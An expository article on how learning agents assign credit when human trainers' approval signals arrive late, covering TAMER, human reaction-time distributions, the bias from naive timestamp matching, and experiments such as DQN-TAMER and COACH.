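# Delayed human feedback and assigning credit to the right agent action

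## What is the problem of delayed human feedback?

Delayed human feedback is a person's judgment of a learning agent's behavior that reaches the agent some time after the behavior. The agent may be a robot, a video game character or any other program that chooses a sequence of actions. A person watches it and signals approval or disapproval, often by pressing a key, and the agent adjusts its behavior to earn more approval. People need time to see what happened, judge it and respond, and most agents do not wait for them. By the time the signal arrives, the agent may have taken several other actions, and the signal does not identify which action the person was judging.

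Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave an early formal description of this setting. Their agent receives a sequence of situations and chances to act, plus occasional positive and negative numbers from someone who watches it and understands what counts as good performance. It must learn to do the task as well as it can from these alone. This kind of teaching is called interactive shaping, after the way animal trainers reward closer and closer approximations to a trick. Researchers still work in this setting. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses numerical feedback that an observer gives while watching the agent, and Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study a closely related problem in which a human supervisor is late in taking control from a robot.

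### A key press and a moving car

In Knox and Stone's experiments, nineteen people trained an agent on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car starts between two steep hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The trainers watched the car on a computer screen and pressed one key to give positive feedback and another to give negative feedback. The agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds.

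Suppose the car has climbed part of the left slope, stalled, and begun to roll back. The agent correctly pushes it to the right, the direction it is rolling. The trainer presses the positive key to approve, but the press registers 0.6 seconds after the push began, and by then the agent has made four more choices. If the latest was a push to the left, the approval arrives just as the agent makes a mistake.

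A *time step* is one round in which the agent observes a state (here, the car's position and speed) and takes an action. Knox and Stone treat it as an interval rather than an instant because each action affects what the trainer sees until the next action replaces it. A state and the action taken in it form a *state-action pair*, written (s, a), and the agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *trainer* is the person with the keys, and each piece of feedback is a *signal*, written h, for instance +1 or −1. The *target action* is the action the trainer meant to judge. The *feedback delay* is the time from the target action to the arrival of the signal, which is 0.6 seconds in the scene above.

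What does the agent do with a signal once it has one? Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER, supposes that the trainer's judgments follow some function H(s, a), the signal this person would give for this action in this state. The agent learns an approximation of it, the *human reward model* Ĥ(s, a), and in each state takes the action for which Ĥ is highest. The approximation can get the numbers wrong as long as it puts the actions in the right order:

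Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

If that holds in every state, an agent that always takes the top-ranked action behaves as though it had the trainer's own function. Learning Ĥ is then a supervised learning problem in which each input is a state-action pair and its label is the trainer's signal. But supervised learning requires labels that are already matched to inputs, and the trainer's key press isn't matched to any particular state-action pair. So before the agent can learn, it must decide how much *credit*, meaning what share of the signal, to assign to each recent state-action pair.

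### Two problems called credit assignment

The phrase "credit assignment" has an older meaning, and the two are easy to confuse.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward, a number that its environment supplies according to a fixed rule. Rewards can be rare. In checkers, for example, the reward may be zero until the game ends, and the agent must then work out which of its moves caused the win or loss. Those moves may have come at any point in the game. An agent that plays enough games will learn from experience which moves tend to lead to defeat.

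When a human trainer's feedback is delayed, the agent has to work out which action it refers to. According to *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020), feedback that arrives at time t could refer to the action at t−1, t−2, or any other back to t−n. The answer depends on what the trainer meant, which the agent can't learn by playing more games. The trainer may also have meant more than one action. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) call this problem "credit assignment" and note that a signal may refer to one state or to a whole sequence of them.

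Knox and Stone claim that an attentive trainer removes the problem of causes and leaves only the problem of reference. A person who understands checkers can foresee where a bad move leads and object at once, even if the move loses no pieces. Her signal already reflects her judgment of the long-run consequences, so the agent doesn't need to trace them. It still has to find the behavior she judged within a short window before the signal, which Knox and Stone consider much easier than searching an entire history.

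That seems right for many tasks, though the evidence is thinner than the confident phrasing suggests. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) only conjecture that a human trainer "largely removes" the problem, and say they have not tested this experimentally. They cite the success of their Tetris agents, which nine people trained using TAMER. By the third game, these agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the best competing method cleared 5. Tetris is slow enough for a trainer to judge each piece separately, so there is hardly any doubt about which action the feedback refers to. The agents' fast learning suggests that working out which actions caused later results was not holding them back either. The comparison is consistent with the claim, but TAMER differed from the competing methods in many other respects, so it doesn't show that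 this is why its agents learned faster. Some of the competing methods also reached far higher scores after hundreds or thousands of games.

The claim also depends on what the trainer can see and foresee. Knox and Stone exclude tasks in which the behavior is sometimes hidden or its results come late. Zhu and colleagues describe another difficult case, in which small errors become apparent only after they have accumulated. For example, a trainer watching a vehicle drift gradually off its path may object only when it has nearly left the road. By then she may be no better able than the learner to tell which steering movement was at fault, in which case her feedback does not solve the credit assignment problem.

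Even when a trainer judges promptly and well, her signals do not behave like an ordinary reward. Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Knox and colleagues observe that delay breaks this property for human signals, because the probability of receiving a signal h depends on earlier state-action pairs as well as the current pair (s, a). For example, a negative signal is likely now if the agent did something foolish half a second ago, even if its current action is sensible. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the recognition that human feedback differs from an ordinary reward in this way as the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive shaping.

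### Counting the delay in actions

How much a 0.6-second feedback delay matters depends first on how many actions the agent takes in that time, which is the delay divided by the length of a time step.

The ratio varies widely between tasks. In Knox and Stone's Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece, and the agent takes fewer than one action per second. In Mountain Car, the agent acts once every 150 milliseconds. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a game controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose every 33 milliseconds whether to drive forward, drive backward, turn either way or do nothing.

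| Task | Length of a time step | Actions that pass in 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | more than 1 second | fewer than 0.6 |
| Mountain Car | about 150 milliseconds | 4 |
| TurtleBot | 33 milliseconds | about 18 |

The same reaction from a trainer can refer to an action a different number of steps back, depending on the task. In Tetris, the feedback usually arrives while the judged piece is still the latest one, so the learner can credit that piece. In Mountain Car, the target action is four steps back, and on the TurtleBot it is eighteen.

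Delayed feedback is hard to assign to the right action because the delay varies. If people always took exactly 0.6 seconds, the learner could count back four steps in Mountain Car, or eighteen on the TurtleBot, and assign the whole signal there. But MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which puts the target action anywhere from 6 to 24 steps back on the TurtleBot and roughly one to five steps back in Mountain Car. The average delay determines how far back the learner should look, and the spread determines how many candidate actions it finds there. Shorter time steps increase both numbers.

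Knox and Stone concluded from their experience and from published studies of human response times that a person can label each action when time steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several time steps per second. They did not try to find the exact speed at which labeling single actions becomes impossible. Slowing the agent down would give the trainer more time, but it may change the character of a simulated task and may be impossible in a physical one, such as helicopter flight.

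Agents can still learn when the ratio is high. The Mountain Car agents spread each signal over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Over twenty attempts, they earned more total reward on average than either of the two conventional reinforcement learning agents that Knox and Stone had tuned for comparison. The advantage was smaller than in Tetris, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell whether timing was the reason.

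The ratio can also exaggerate the difficulty, because a fast agent often repeats itself. If a robot has driven forward for twenty consecutive steps in much the same surroundings, it hardly matters which step receives the approval. Mistakes do more harm around the moments when the action changes. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. When several actions had the same predicted reward, their robot, Nexi, repeated its previous action, partly to reduce early errors from action changes whose timing was unclear to the trainer.

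Nexi also shows that long time steps are not always sufficient. Knox and colleagues chose steps of 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still and 2.5 seconds for turning, so that each action would stay visible long enough for the trainer to target it. These steps were far longer than most reactions, but the robot took time to start moving visibly after each change of action. Its log recorded the new action as under way while the trainer was still watching the old one, so her feedback could be credited to the wrong action. The number in the table therefore assumes that the trainer sees an action begin when the agent begins it, which is safe to assume on a screen but less so on a physical robot.

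### Why delays in machines are easier to undo

Engineers also write about "delayed feedback" in reinforcement learning, and they usually mean the time that sensors, motors and communication links take. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, study an agent that at time t observes the state from Δ steps earlier, where Δ is a known constant. The standard remedy is to combine that old state with the actions the agent has taken since,

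x_t = (s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1}),

and to treat the combination as the state. This restores the Markov property at a price, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with Δ, and Lee and colleagues propose a way to shrink it. That is a real difficulty, but nobody in this setting has to wonder which moment an observation belongs to.

Even when a delay is random, it can still be measured exactly once the message arrives. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) considers an agent that controls a machine over a network and cannot know, when it chooses an action, how long the action will take to reach the machine. A component next to the machine stamps each outgoing observation with the time u on its own clock. The agent copies the stamp onto its reply, and when the reply arrives at time t, the component subtracts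 u from t to get the delay. A reply stamped 17 that arrives at 20 has a delay of 3 steps. Both times come from the same clock, so the agent and the machine don't need synchronized clocks.

A key press gives the learner t but not u, and it specifies neither the delay nor the target action. The learner has a complete record of what the agent did and when, so it could look up the target action if it knew the delay, or compute the delay if it knew the target action.

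Engineers can measure the delay in equipment before using it. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that plays video games by watching a screen and moving a joystick. A calibration tool displays a marker that commands a particular action, starts a timer, and stops it when the controller's wires carry that action. Over 30 trials for each pair of actions, the response time was roughly 165 milliseconds. This works because the tool produces the stimulus, so it is clear which response belongs to it. An experimenter can time a person in the same way, by showing one thing and waiting for one response. During training, however, the trainer watches a continuous stream of behavior and decides for herself what deserves a comment, and no instrument records the moment that prompted it.

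A calibrated figure would also soon become inaccurate. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) notes that a trainer's delay depends on how well she is concentrating and on how complex the states and actions are, all of which can change within a session. Zhu and colleagues similarly consider takeover delays less predictable than the latency of remotely operated robots. A learner can still assign a probability to each possible feedback delay, forming a *delay distribution*, and use it to judge which past actions the feedback is more likely to be about. The accuracy of this estimate is limited by what is known about how long people take to respond.

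## How long do people take to react to what an agent does?

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a key about 0.2 seconds after it does. A trainer has more steps to complete when the car in Mountain Car begins to push right. She has to notice the push, judge whether right is the correct direction given how the car is rolling, decide whether to give feedback and with which key, and move her finger. Each step can add to the feedback delay, but the steps can overlap, since she may already be resting a finger on the key she expects to need.

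Psychologists estimate how long such stages take by comparing tasks that require different stages. A simple reaction task has one stimulus and one response, so the person only has to notice the stimulus and move. Young adults usually take 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. In a choice reaction task, such as pressing the left key for a red light and the right key for a green one, the person must also identify the light and select a key. This typically adds a tenth of a second or more, and the time increases with the number of alternatives. The physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced this subtraction method in the 1860s. It assumes that adding a stage doesn't change the others, which later psychologists disputed, so the differences are rough estimates.

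Neither task requires the person to judge whether what she saw was a good idea. Both also begin with a stimulus that appears all at once, whereas Nexi's movements became visible gradually. When Knox and colleagues trained the robot, it drove forward at 0.075 meters per second, so even at full speed it covered only 1.5 centimeters in 0.2 seconds. Just noticing that such a robot had started to move could take longer than an entire simple reaction.

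### Why some responses come very late

Response times have a lower limit because signals need time to travel through the eyes, brain and muscles. They have no comparable upper limit, since a person can hesitate, check again or get distracted. A histogram of response times is therefore right-skewed, rising steeply on the left and trailing off slowly on the right.

The ex-Gaussian distribution is a common way to describe that shape. It treats each response time T as the sum of two independent random parts:

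T = X + Y,

where X follows a normal distribution with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma), and Y follows an exponential distribution with mean τ (tau). The normal part produces the steep rise and the exponential part produces the long tail. The mean response time is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the density is

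f(t) = (1/τ) · exp(σ²/(2τ²) − (t − μ)/τ) · Φ((t − μ)/σ − σ/τ).

Raising μ moves the whole curve to the right, including the fastest responses, while raising τ stretches the tail and leaves the fastest responses almost where they were. The mean alone doesn't show which parameter changed, because adding a tenth of a second to either parameter raises the mean by the same amount.

William Hockley used this distinction in *Analysis of Response Time Distributions in the Study of Cognitive Processes* (1984), which Knox and Stone cite as evidence about trainers' response times. He compared visual search, in which a person looks for an item among several on a display, with memory search, in which a person memorizes a short list and then judges whether a given item was on it. In both tasks, the average response became slower as the number of items grew.

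In visual search, most of the slowing came from an increase in μ. In memory search, μ and τ both increased, τ much more than μ, and σ changed little. Hockley's histograms for one participant show the same difference. As the number of items grew, the leading edge of the visual search times moved later, while the leading edge of the memory search times stayed nearly fixed and the tail lengthened.

Hockley wanted to know how people search. If they check items one at a time and each check takes about the same time, extra items should delay even the fastest responses, and most of the increase in response time should appear in μ. The visual search results fit that account, but the memory search results do not.

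The difference determines how much a harder judgment interferes with a learner's credit assignment. The figures below are invented for illustration, with σ fixed at 0.05 seconds. Both harder judgments take 0.8 seconds on average.

| Judgment | μ | τ | Mean delay | Middle 90% of delays | Mountain Car actions in that span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 to 1.0 s | about 4 |
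| Harder, with larger μ | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 0.6 to 1.2 s | about 4 |
| Harder, with larger τ | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 to 1.6 s | about 8 |

The larger μ only moves the search 0.2 seconds further back, while the larger τ doubles the number of candidate actions.

In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox and colleagues compare a trainer's judgment to visual search, since the trainer watches a display and evaluates what she sees. But she may also have to remember how the agent behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by a short route without crossing forbidden squares. After two rounds of bad, mediocre or good behavior, every dog took the mediocre route, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The median rating was 24 if the dog had behaved badly before, −23.5 if it had taken the same mediocre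 route, and −18 if it had behaved well.

The same step earned praise or criticism depending on what the trainer remembered. The experiment collected ratings after each step but did not report how long people took, so it can't show that remembering made the longest delays longer. Still, it suggests that judging an agent is partly memory search. If so, harder judgments would make the delay both longer and more variable.

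### Where the range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds comes from

MacGlashan and colleagues say that feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, citing W. Bradley Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*. This reads like a measurement, but elsewhere in the paper they cite the same dissertation for a setting that makes the TAMER algorithm spread each signal evenly over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. They call these values typical for agents that act quickly. Knox and colleagues used the same setting for Nexi and also cite the dissertation for its earlier use, but they don't report that anyone timed trainers to obtain it.

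In the dissertation's abstract, Knox describes two psychological studies of trainers. In one he changed the role that trainers believed they had, and in the other he had the agent misbehave at specific times. He examined the effects on the trainers' behavior and the agents' performance, and he mentions no study of reaction times. The body of the dissertation may still contain a measurement of them, but the later papers' use of the range suggests that it began as a reasonable assumption and that MacGlashan and colleagues then restated it as a fact about people.

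The earlier history of the setting supports the same conclusion. Knox and his coauthors relied on Hockley's response times in the two 2009 papers but chose different minimums, 0.3 seconds in *Design Principles* and 0.2 seconds in the TAMER paper. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone then set the maximum at 0.6 seconds and reported no timing of trainers to support it. The maximum had risen to 0.8 seconds by the time of the work with Nexi.

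*Design Principles* also proposes a right-skewed gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28 to approximate Hockley's histograms. If the distribution starts at the 0.3-second minimum and 0.28 is its scale in seconds, its mean is 0.86 seconds and about 47% of responses come later than 0.8 seconds. A 0.9-second delay is ordinary under this distribution but has zero probability under the later setting.

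The curve may overestimate trainers' reaction times because it approximates how long people took to report correctly that an item was absent, and confirming an absence usually takes longer than spotting something present. However, the range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds lacks a tail, the most consistent feature of response times. Agents have learned from feedback credited using that range, so it was good enough for those tasks, but this doesn't show that it describes people accurately.

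To measure the delay during training, an experimenter would need events that a trainer could hardly misinterpret. Knox's second study suggests one way to create them. The experimenter could choose when a competent agent starts to misbehave, then measure the time until the trainer's first negative signal. This would measure the delay only for obvious mistakes, and a trainer would presumably take longer to react to a doubtful one.

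### What makes the delay longer or shorter

People differ in speed, and *Design Principles* proposes, but does not test, a way to adjust for this. The learner starts with a range of plausible gamma distributions centered on the one that approximates Hockley's data. The trainer then performs a visual search task, and the learner uses her response times to update the weight it gives each distribution by Bayes' rule. This would capture how quickly she searches a screen and presses a key but, like any calibration done beforehand, would miss later changes in her attention.

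A distracted trainer may give a signal late or not at all. In Knox and Stone's method, the agent learns nothing when no signal comes, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. A late signal is harder to handle because it looks the same as an on-time signal about a more recent action.

A trainer may also wait on purpose. In their paper on Nexi, Knox and colleagues say TAMER assumes that feedback is late only by the time the trainer needs to form an evaluation and communicate it. This holds if she can judge an action as soon as she sees it. But in Mountain Car, she may not be able to tell whether a climbing car has enough speed to reach the top, so she may wait until it gets there or rolls back. The delay then depends mainly on how long the car takes to climb, which may be several seconds and can't be predicted from a study of reaction times. A more experienced trainer might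 recognize from the car's speed that it will succeed and press the key much sooner.

Repeated key presses lengthen the delay as well. In both TAMER and MacGlashan and colleagues' system, a trainer can express stronger approval by pressing the key more times in quick succession. If she first presses 0.6 seconds after a good action, then three more times at 0.2-second intervals, the last press comes 1.2 seconds after the action. All four presses are meant for the same action, but a learner that treats them as separate signals may credit the later ones to whatever the agent did next.

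### Signals about a whole sequence

So far each feedback signal has been about one action, and Knox and Stone build the same assumption into TAMER. They concede that it will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the learner spreads credit over several recent actions. That defense is fair when the trainer is judging a movement that lasts half a second, but it fails when she is judging something much longer.

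In MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot experiment, for example, the trainer, who was one of the paper's authors, taught the robot to follow a pink ball and then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. When the robot arrived, the trainer gave a reward of +4, intended for everything it had done on the way: turning to face the cylinder, driving toward it and stopping. This reward had no single delay, because the robot had stopped a fraction of a second earlier but had turned well before that.

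At the TurtleBot's speed, a five-second approach would contain about 150 state-action pairs, while a range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds covers about 18. The researchers' algorithm, COACH, let the trainer choose a signal that applied to actions far in the past, and the robot learned to drive to the cylinder without the ball. The same training failed with TAMER. The researchers had expected this because trainers using TAMER cannot reinforce a long history of behavior.

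The comparison is suggestive, but it involved only one expert trainer. The short range may also not be the only reason TAMER failed on this robot, because TAMER tended to forget earlier lessons when the trainer taught new ones. The researchers attributed this forgetting to how TAMER interprets the size of a reward.

### Signals about an action still to come

A trainer can also react to what she expects the agent to do. *Design Principles* gives the example of a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner has no objection to staring, but she shouts "No!" because she infers that the dog is about to eat the cupcake and wants to stop it.

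Knox and colleagues recount that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found evidence of such feedback in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). People trained an agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and added the trainer's rewards to those from the environment. Trainers could also click on an object to attach a reward to it, which showed part of their intention in a way that an ordinary key press does not.

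Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave positive rewards to empty bowls or trays on a shelf while the agent was facing them. The agent had never handled these objects, so the rewards could hardly be praise for something it had already done with them. From this and from interviews, Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that many people were rewarding what the agent was about to do, as well as what it had just done.

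Most trainers did this at least once, but the count doesn't give the share of all signals about future actions. Being able to click on an object may also have encouraged people to point out what the agent should use next. The interviews make it less likely that the clicks were accidental, but they don't show how often people do the same with two plain keys.

If the agent does pick up the bowl, the feedback delay is negative, because the signal came before its target action. A learner that looks only backward will credit the turn toward the shelf, which may do little harm, since the turn was a step toward picking up the bowl. But if the agent turns away without touching the bowl, the action the trainer approved of never happened, and the learner can't find it in the record, whatever delay it assumes.

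Warnings have the same structure. Knox and colleagues imagine a trainer sending repeated negative signals as an agent walks toward a cliff. If the warnings work, the agent doesn't fall, so the record never contains the event she was warning about. They conjecture that an agent would learn better if it could use feedback about its intentions, especially if it showed the trainer what it planned to do. But they see no obvious rule for dividing credit between past and future actions, and suggest that the agent may need another cue from the trainer to tell which she means.

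## What goes wrong when a signal is matched to the action under way?

Naive timestamp matching, the simplest way to use a signal, assigns all of it to the action under way when it arrives. The basic version of Knox and Stone's TAMER works this way. On each time step, it collects the trainer's signals since the previous step, compares them with the value that the human reward model Ĥ predicted for the latest action, and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the difference.

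Matching a signal to the action under way usually credits the right action in Tetris. In Mountain Car, the next action begins before even the fastest trainer can respond, so it would never credit the action the trainer was responding to. Knox and Stone report no Mountain Car run with the basic version, so their results don't show how badly it would have done.

### Why more feedback does not correct the estimate

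Let p(k) be the probability that a signal arrives k time steps after its target action. Suppose that the trainer is equally likely to comment on any action and that the delay doesn't depend on which action it was. A signal that arrives while the agent is taking action a in state s then refers to the current pair with probability p(0), to the previous pair with probability p(1), and so on. Naive matching labels the current pair with the signal in every case, so the expected label is

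E[label | s, a] = Σₖ p(k) · E[H(s_{t−k}, a_{t−k}) | s_t = s, a_t = a].

The expectation on the right is the trainer's average judgment of what the agent did k steps earlier, counting only the occasions when it is now taking a in s. For k = 0 this is simply H(s, a), which can be separated from the rest:

E[label | s, a] = p(0) · H(s, a) + Σₖ≥₁ p(k) · E[H(s_{t−k}, a_{t−k}) | s_t = s, a_t = a].

A learner that keeps reducing its prediction error stops changing, on average, when its prediction equals the mean label. Ĥ(s, a) therefore settles at this sum instead of H(s, a). More signals make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they don't bring the sum closer to H(s, a). This error is a bias, so it doesn't average out as noise does.

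A biased Ĥ can still produce good behavior, since the agent only needs it to rank the actions in each state correctly. If the agent picks each action by flipping a coin, its current choice in a given state is independent of its earlier ones. The earlier steps then add the same amount to the label of every action in that state, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the gap between a good action and a bad one shrinks to p(0) times its true size. If p(0) is 0.25, the gap is a quarter as large, and the learner needs about 16 times as many signals to detect it with the same amount of noise. If p(0) is zero, as in Mountain Car, the gap disappears.

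The ranking can reverse only if the current action carries information about the earlier ones, as it does whenever good actions tend to follow bad ones.

### A case in which both signs come out wrong

In this hypothetical example with made-up numbers, an agent alternates between a good action A, which the trainer values at +1, and a bad action B, which she values at −1. She gives feedback on every action, and her signal arrives during that action with probability 0.25 and one step later with probability 0.75.

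Whenever the agent is taking A, the previous action was B. The average label for A is therefore

0.25 × (+1) + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5,

and the average label for B is

0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × (+1) = +0.5.

The learner rates A as bad and B as good, although all of the trainer's judgments were correct. Even a million signals would give the same two estimates, with less uncertainty.

The result is different if the trainer comments only on mistakes. Every signal is then −1 and refers to B, but three quarters of them arrive during A. Because TAMER learns nothing from silence, both actions receive only the label −1, and both estimates move toward −1. A's estimate falls faster because A receives three times as many signals, so A, the good action, looks worse than B until both estimates reach −1 and the two look the same.

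An agent that acts on its estimates will not keep alternating, though. Once B looks better, the agent repeats B, and every signal is then a −1 meant for B. The estimate for B falls until A looks better and the agent switches. The first signal after the switch is still likely to be a late −1 for B, which may make the agent switch back. But if it happens to take A twice in a row, every signal that arrives during the second A refers to A, and the learner receives correct labels from then on. The bias in this example lasts only as long as the rapid switching does. It is harder to escape in real tasks, because an agent often has to change its action when the state changes. In Mountain Car, for example, the car can't reach the top by always pushing the same way.

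### Errors just after a change of behavior

Most agents switch between good and bad actions, but not on every step. Suppose an agent takes ten good steps, then ten bad ones, and repeats this pattern. The trainer comments on every step, and her signals always arrive three steps late. After each switch, the first three labels are wrong because they were meant for steps in the previous run. The other seven are correct, so 30% of the labels are wrong.

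If the delay is a constant d steps and each run lasts L steps, with d ≤ L, the share of wrong labels is d/L and the average label for a good step is 1 − 2d/L. The same formulas hold for a variable delay if d is its mean and no delay is longer than a run. In the alternating example, d is 0.75 and L is 1, so the average label for a good step is again −0.5.

| Length of each run | Wrong labels with a three-step delay | Average label, good steps | Average label, bad steps |
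|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | −1 | +1 |
| 6 steps | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 30% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 30 steps | 10% | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The signs are wrong when the run length L is between d and 2d, and become right for longer runs. For a delay of 0.6 seconds, they are wrong for runs of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Shortening the time steps doesn't change this range, because it adds correct and incorrect labels in the same proportion. The result depends on how long the agent keeps behaving well or badly relative to the trainer's response time.

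The averages in the table don't show where the errors fall. If a faulty key reversed 30% of the trainer's signals at random, good steps would also receive an average label of +0.4, but in every state, so the agent would still rank its actions correctly. With a three-step delay, the first three good steps of a run receive −1 and the other seven receive +1. Ĥ(s, a) includes the state so that the learner can tell different situations apart. If it can distinguish the first three steps from the later ones, it will learn the wrong value for those three, however many correct labels the later steps receive.

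Those first steps are often the ones that matter most, and naive matching punishes recoveries and rewards new mistakes. For example, a robot car might drift toward the edge of a road and then steer back. As it begins to steer back, complaints about the drift arrive, and the model learns that steering back from the edge is bad. When the car later begins to drift out of the middle of the lane, praise for its earlier good driving arrives, and the model learns that drifting out of the lane is good.

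Matching a signal to the action under way also fails to distinguish between the choices available at a given moment. At the edge of the road, a car that steers back and a car that keeps drifting both receive a complaint, because both have been drifting for the past three steps. The trainer's opinion of the choice arrives three steps later, when the car that steered back is closer to the middle, and her approval is credited to whatever it is doing at that point.

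When the delay varies, so does the number of mislabeled steps after the agent switches actions. The first step after a switch gets the wrong label whenever the delay is at least one step, the second whenever it is at least two, and so on. The probability of a wrong label therefore falls after a switch at the same rate as the tail of the delay distribution. If harder judgments lengthen that tail, as memory search did in Hockley's experiments, feedback on a mistake can keep arriving well into the agent's recovery.

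### When the learner can choose longer runs

Statisticians have studied a simpler form of the same problem. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among K actions, each with its own unknown average reward, and there are no states. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) considers a player whose rewards arrive after random delays. At the end of each round, the player sees only the sum of the rewards that have just arrived and can't tell which earlier actions produced them. An advertiser is in this position when sales come in some time after several advertisements have run.

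They write that assigning credit here "would be hopeless in a passive learning setting" without further information about how the observations arose. An active player can choose its actions, so their algorithm plays each one many times in succession, and most of the rewards arriving during a run come from the action being played. It averages those rewards, drops any action whose average is clearly below the best, and gives the remaining actions more plays before comparing them again. A few rewards from the previous action still arrive at the start of each run, but the runs are long enough that these are unlikely to change the comparison.

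The method works surprisingly well. The usual measure is regret, the total expected reward a player loses by not choosing the best action every time. Over T rounds with a mean delay of E[τ], Pike-Burke and colleagues proved a worst-case bound on regret of order

√(KT log K) + K · E[τ]

when the delays have a known upper limit that is not too large compared with T. This matches the bound for a player who learns exactly which action earned each reward. The part due to delay, K · E[τ], doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

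More data removes the bias here because it comes in longer runs. In the example above, dividing a thousand steps into runs of ten leaves 30% of the labels wrong, while runs of a hundred leave 3% wrong. But the player can keep repeating an action only because doing so changes nothing else. A robot that drives forward for a hundred steps ends up somewhere else, and if forward was the wrong choice, the trainer has to watch it make the same mistake a hundred times. The proof also requires each action's average reward to stay fixed and the player to know the mean delay or an upper bound on it. Neither assumption is safe with a trainer whose ratings depend on how the agent behaved before.

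### A test with a simulated trainer

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa and colleagues compared learning with and without delayed feedback in an 8-by-8 maze. The agent started five squares from the goal and could move in four directions. The environment gave it −0.01 for each step and +1 for reaching the goal. A program acted as the trainer, giving +1 if a move reduced the distance to the goal and −1 if it did not. This removed the variation between people and let the experimenters set the delay exactly. In the delayed condition, a signal arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1.

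Comparing two of the four learning methods shows the effect of ignoring the delay. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate each action's long-run reward. It received no feedback from the trainer. The second was the same network with naive reward shaping, which added each of the trainer's signals to the environment's reward on the step when it arrived. The experimenters averaged 30 runs of each method, three from each of ten starting conditions, after trimming extreme results.

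Naive reward shaping outperformed plain DQN when feedback came without delay, but a delay averaging 0.8 steps reduced its performance to about that of plain DQN, even though the trainer never made a mistake.

Before presenting their experiments, Arakawa and colleagues make the stronger claim that feedback can have "totally 'negative' effects" on a learner that ignores delay. Their discussion of the results doesn't support this. If the shaped agent performed about as well as an agent with no trainer, the late feedback neither helped nor harmed it. A shorter version of *DQN-TAMER* omits the naive method and the claim, and reports the maze results only for delayed feedback.

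Harm is possible in principle with these delays. If the agent shuttles between two neighboring squares, one move toward the goal and one away, the average label for the good move is

0.3 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.2.

If the agent instead walks steadily toward the goal, every signal is +1 and the delay does no damage. An agent that does some of each could get feedback that helps in some places and hurts in others. DQN also reduces the effect because it values an action partly by the rewards that follow it, so a signal that arrives a step late can still indirectly raise the estimated value of its target action. A learner that models only the trainer's immediate judgment, as TAMER does, can't recover credit this way, so the maze result may understate the damage that naive matching would do to it.

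The other two methods allowed for the delay. Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER with a neural network, learned only from the trainer's feedback, while DQN-TAMER combined a model of that feedback with DQN's estimates of long-run reward. Both assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, although the true probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The experimenters chose this mismatch because nobody knows the true distribution for a real trainer. When feedback was late and infrequent, DQN-TAMER performed best.

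This is weak evidence that a wrong delay assumption does little harm. The assumed and true delays covered the same three steps and had similar means, at 1.0 and 0.8 steps. A real trainer's signal might fall outside that range, for example by arriving four steps late. The experiment also had no condition in which the learner used the true probabilities, so the effect of the mismatch is unknown. Besides treating delay differently from naive reward shaping, DQN-TAMER kept the trainer's feedback separate from the environment's reward and relied on that feedback less as training went on. Deep TAMER handled delay the same way as DQN-TAMER but did particularly poorly when feedback was infrequent.

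### Why the cost with human trainers is hard to find

Later work has mostly corrected for delay without measuring the effect of the correction. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), researchers had largely not explored which delay distribution works best.

In one of the larger studies, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people with no prior training in the tasks each rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a window. The program shifted all the ratings back by one fixed delay and added them to the environment's reward. Ten minutes of this feedback raised the agents' success rate by up to 30% over the same kind of learning without a trainer. Late human feedback can therefore be useful after a rough correction, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the correction.

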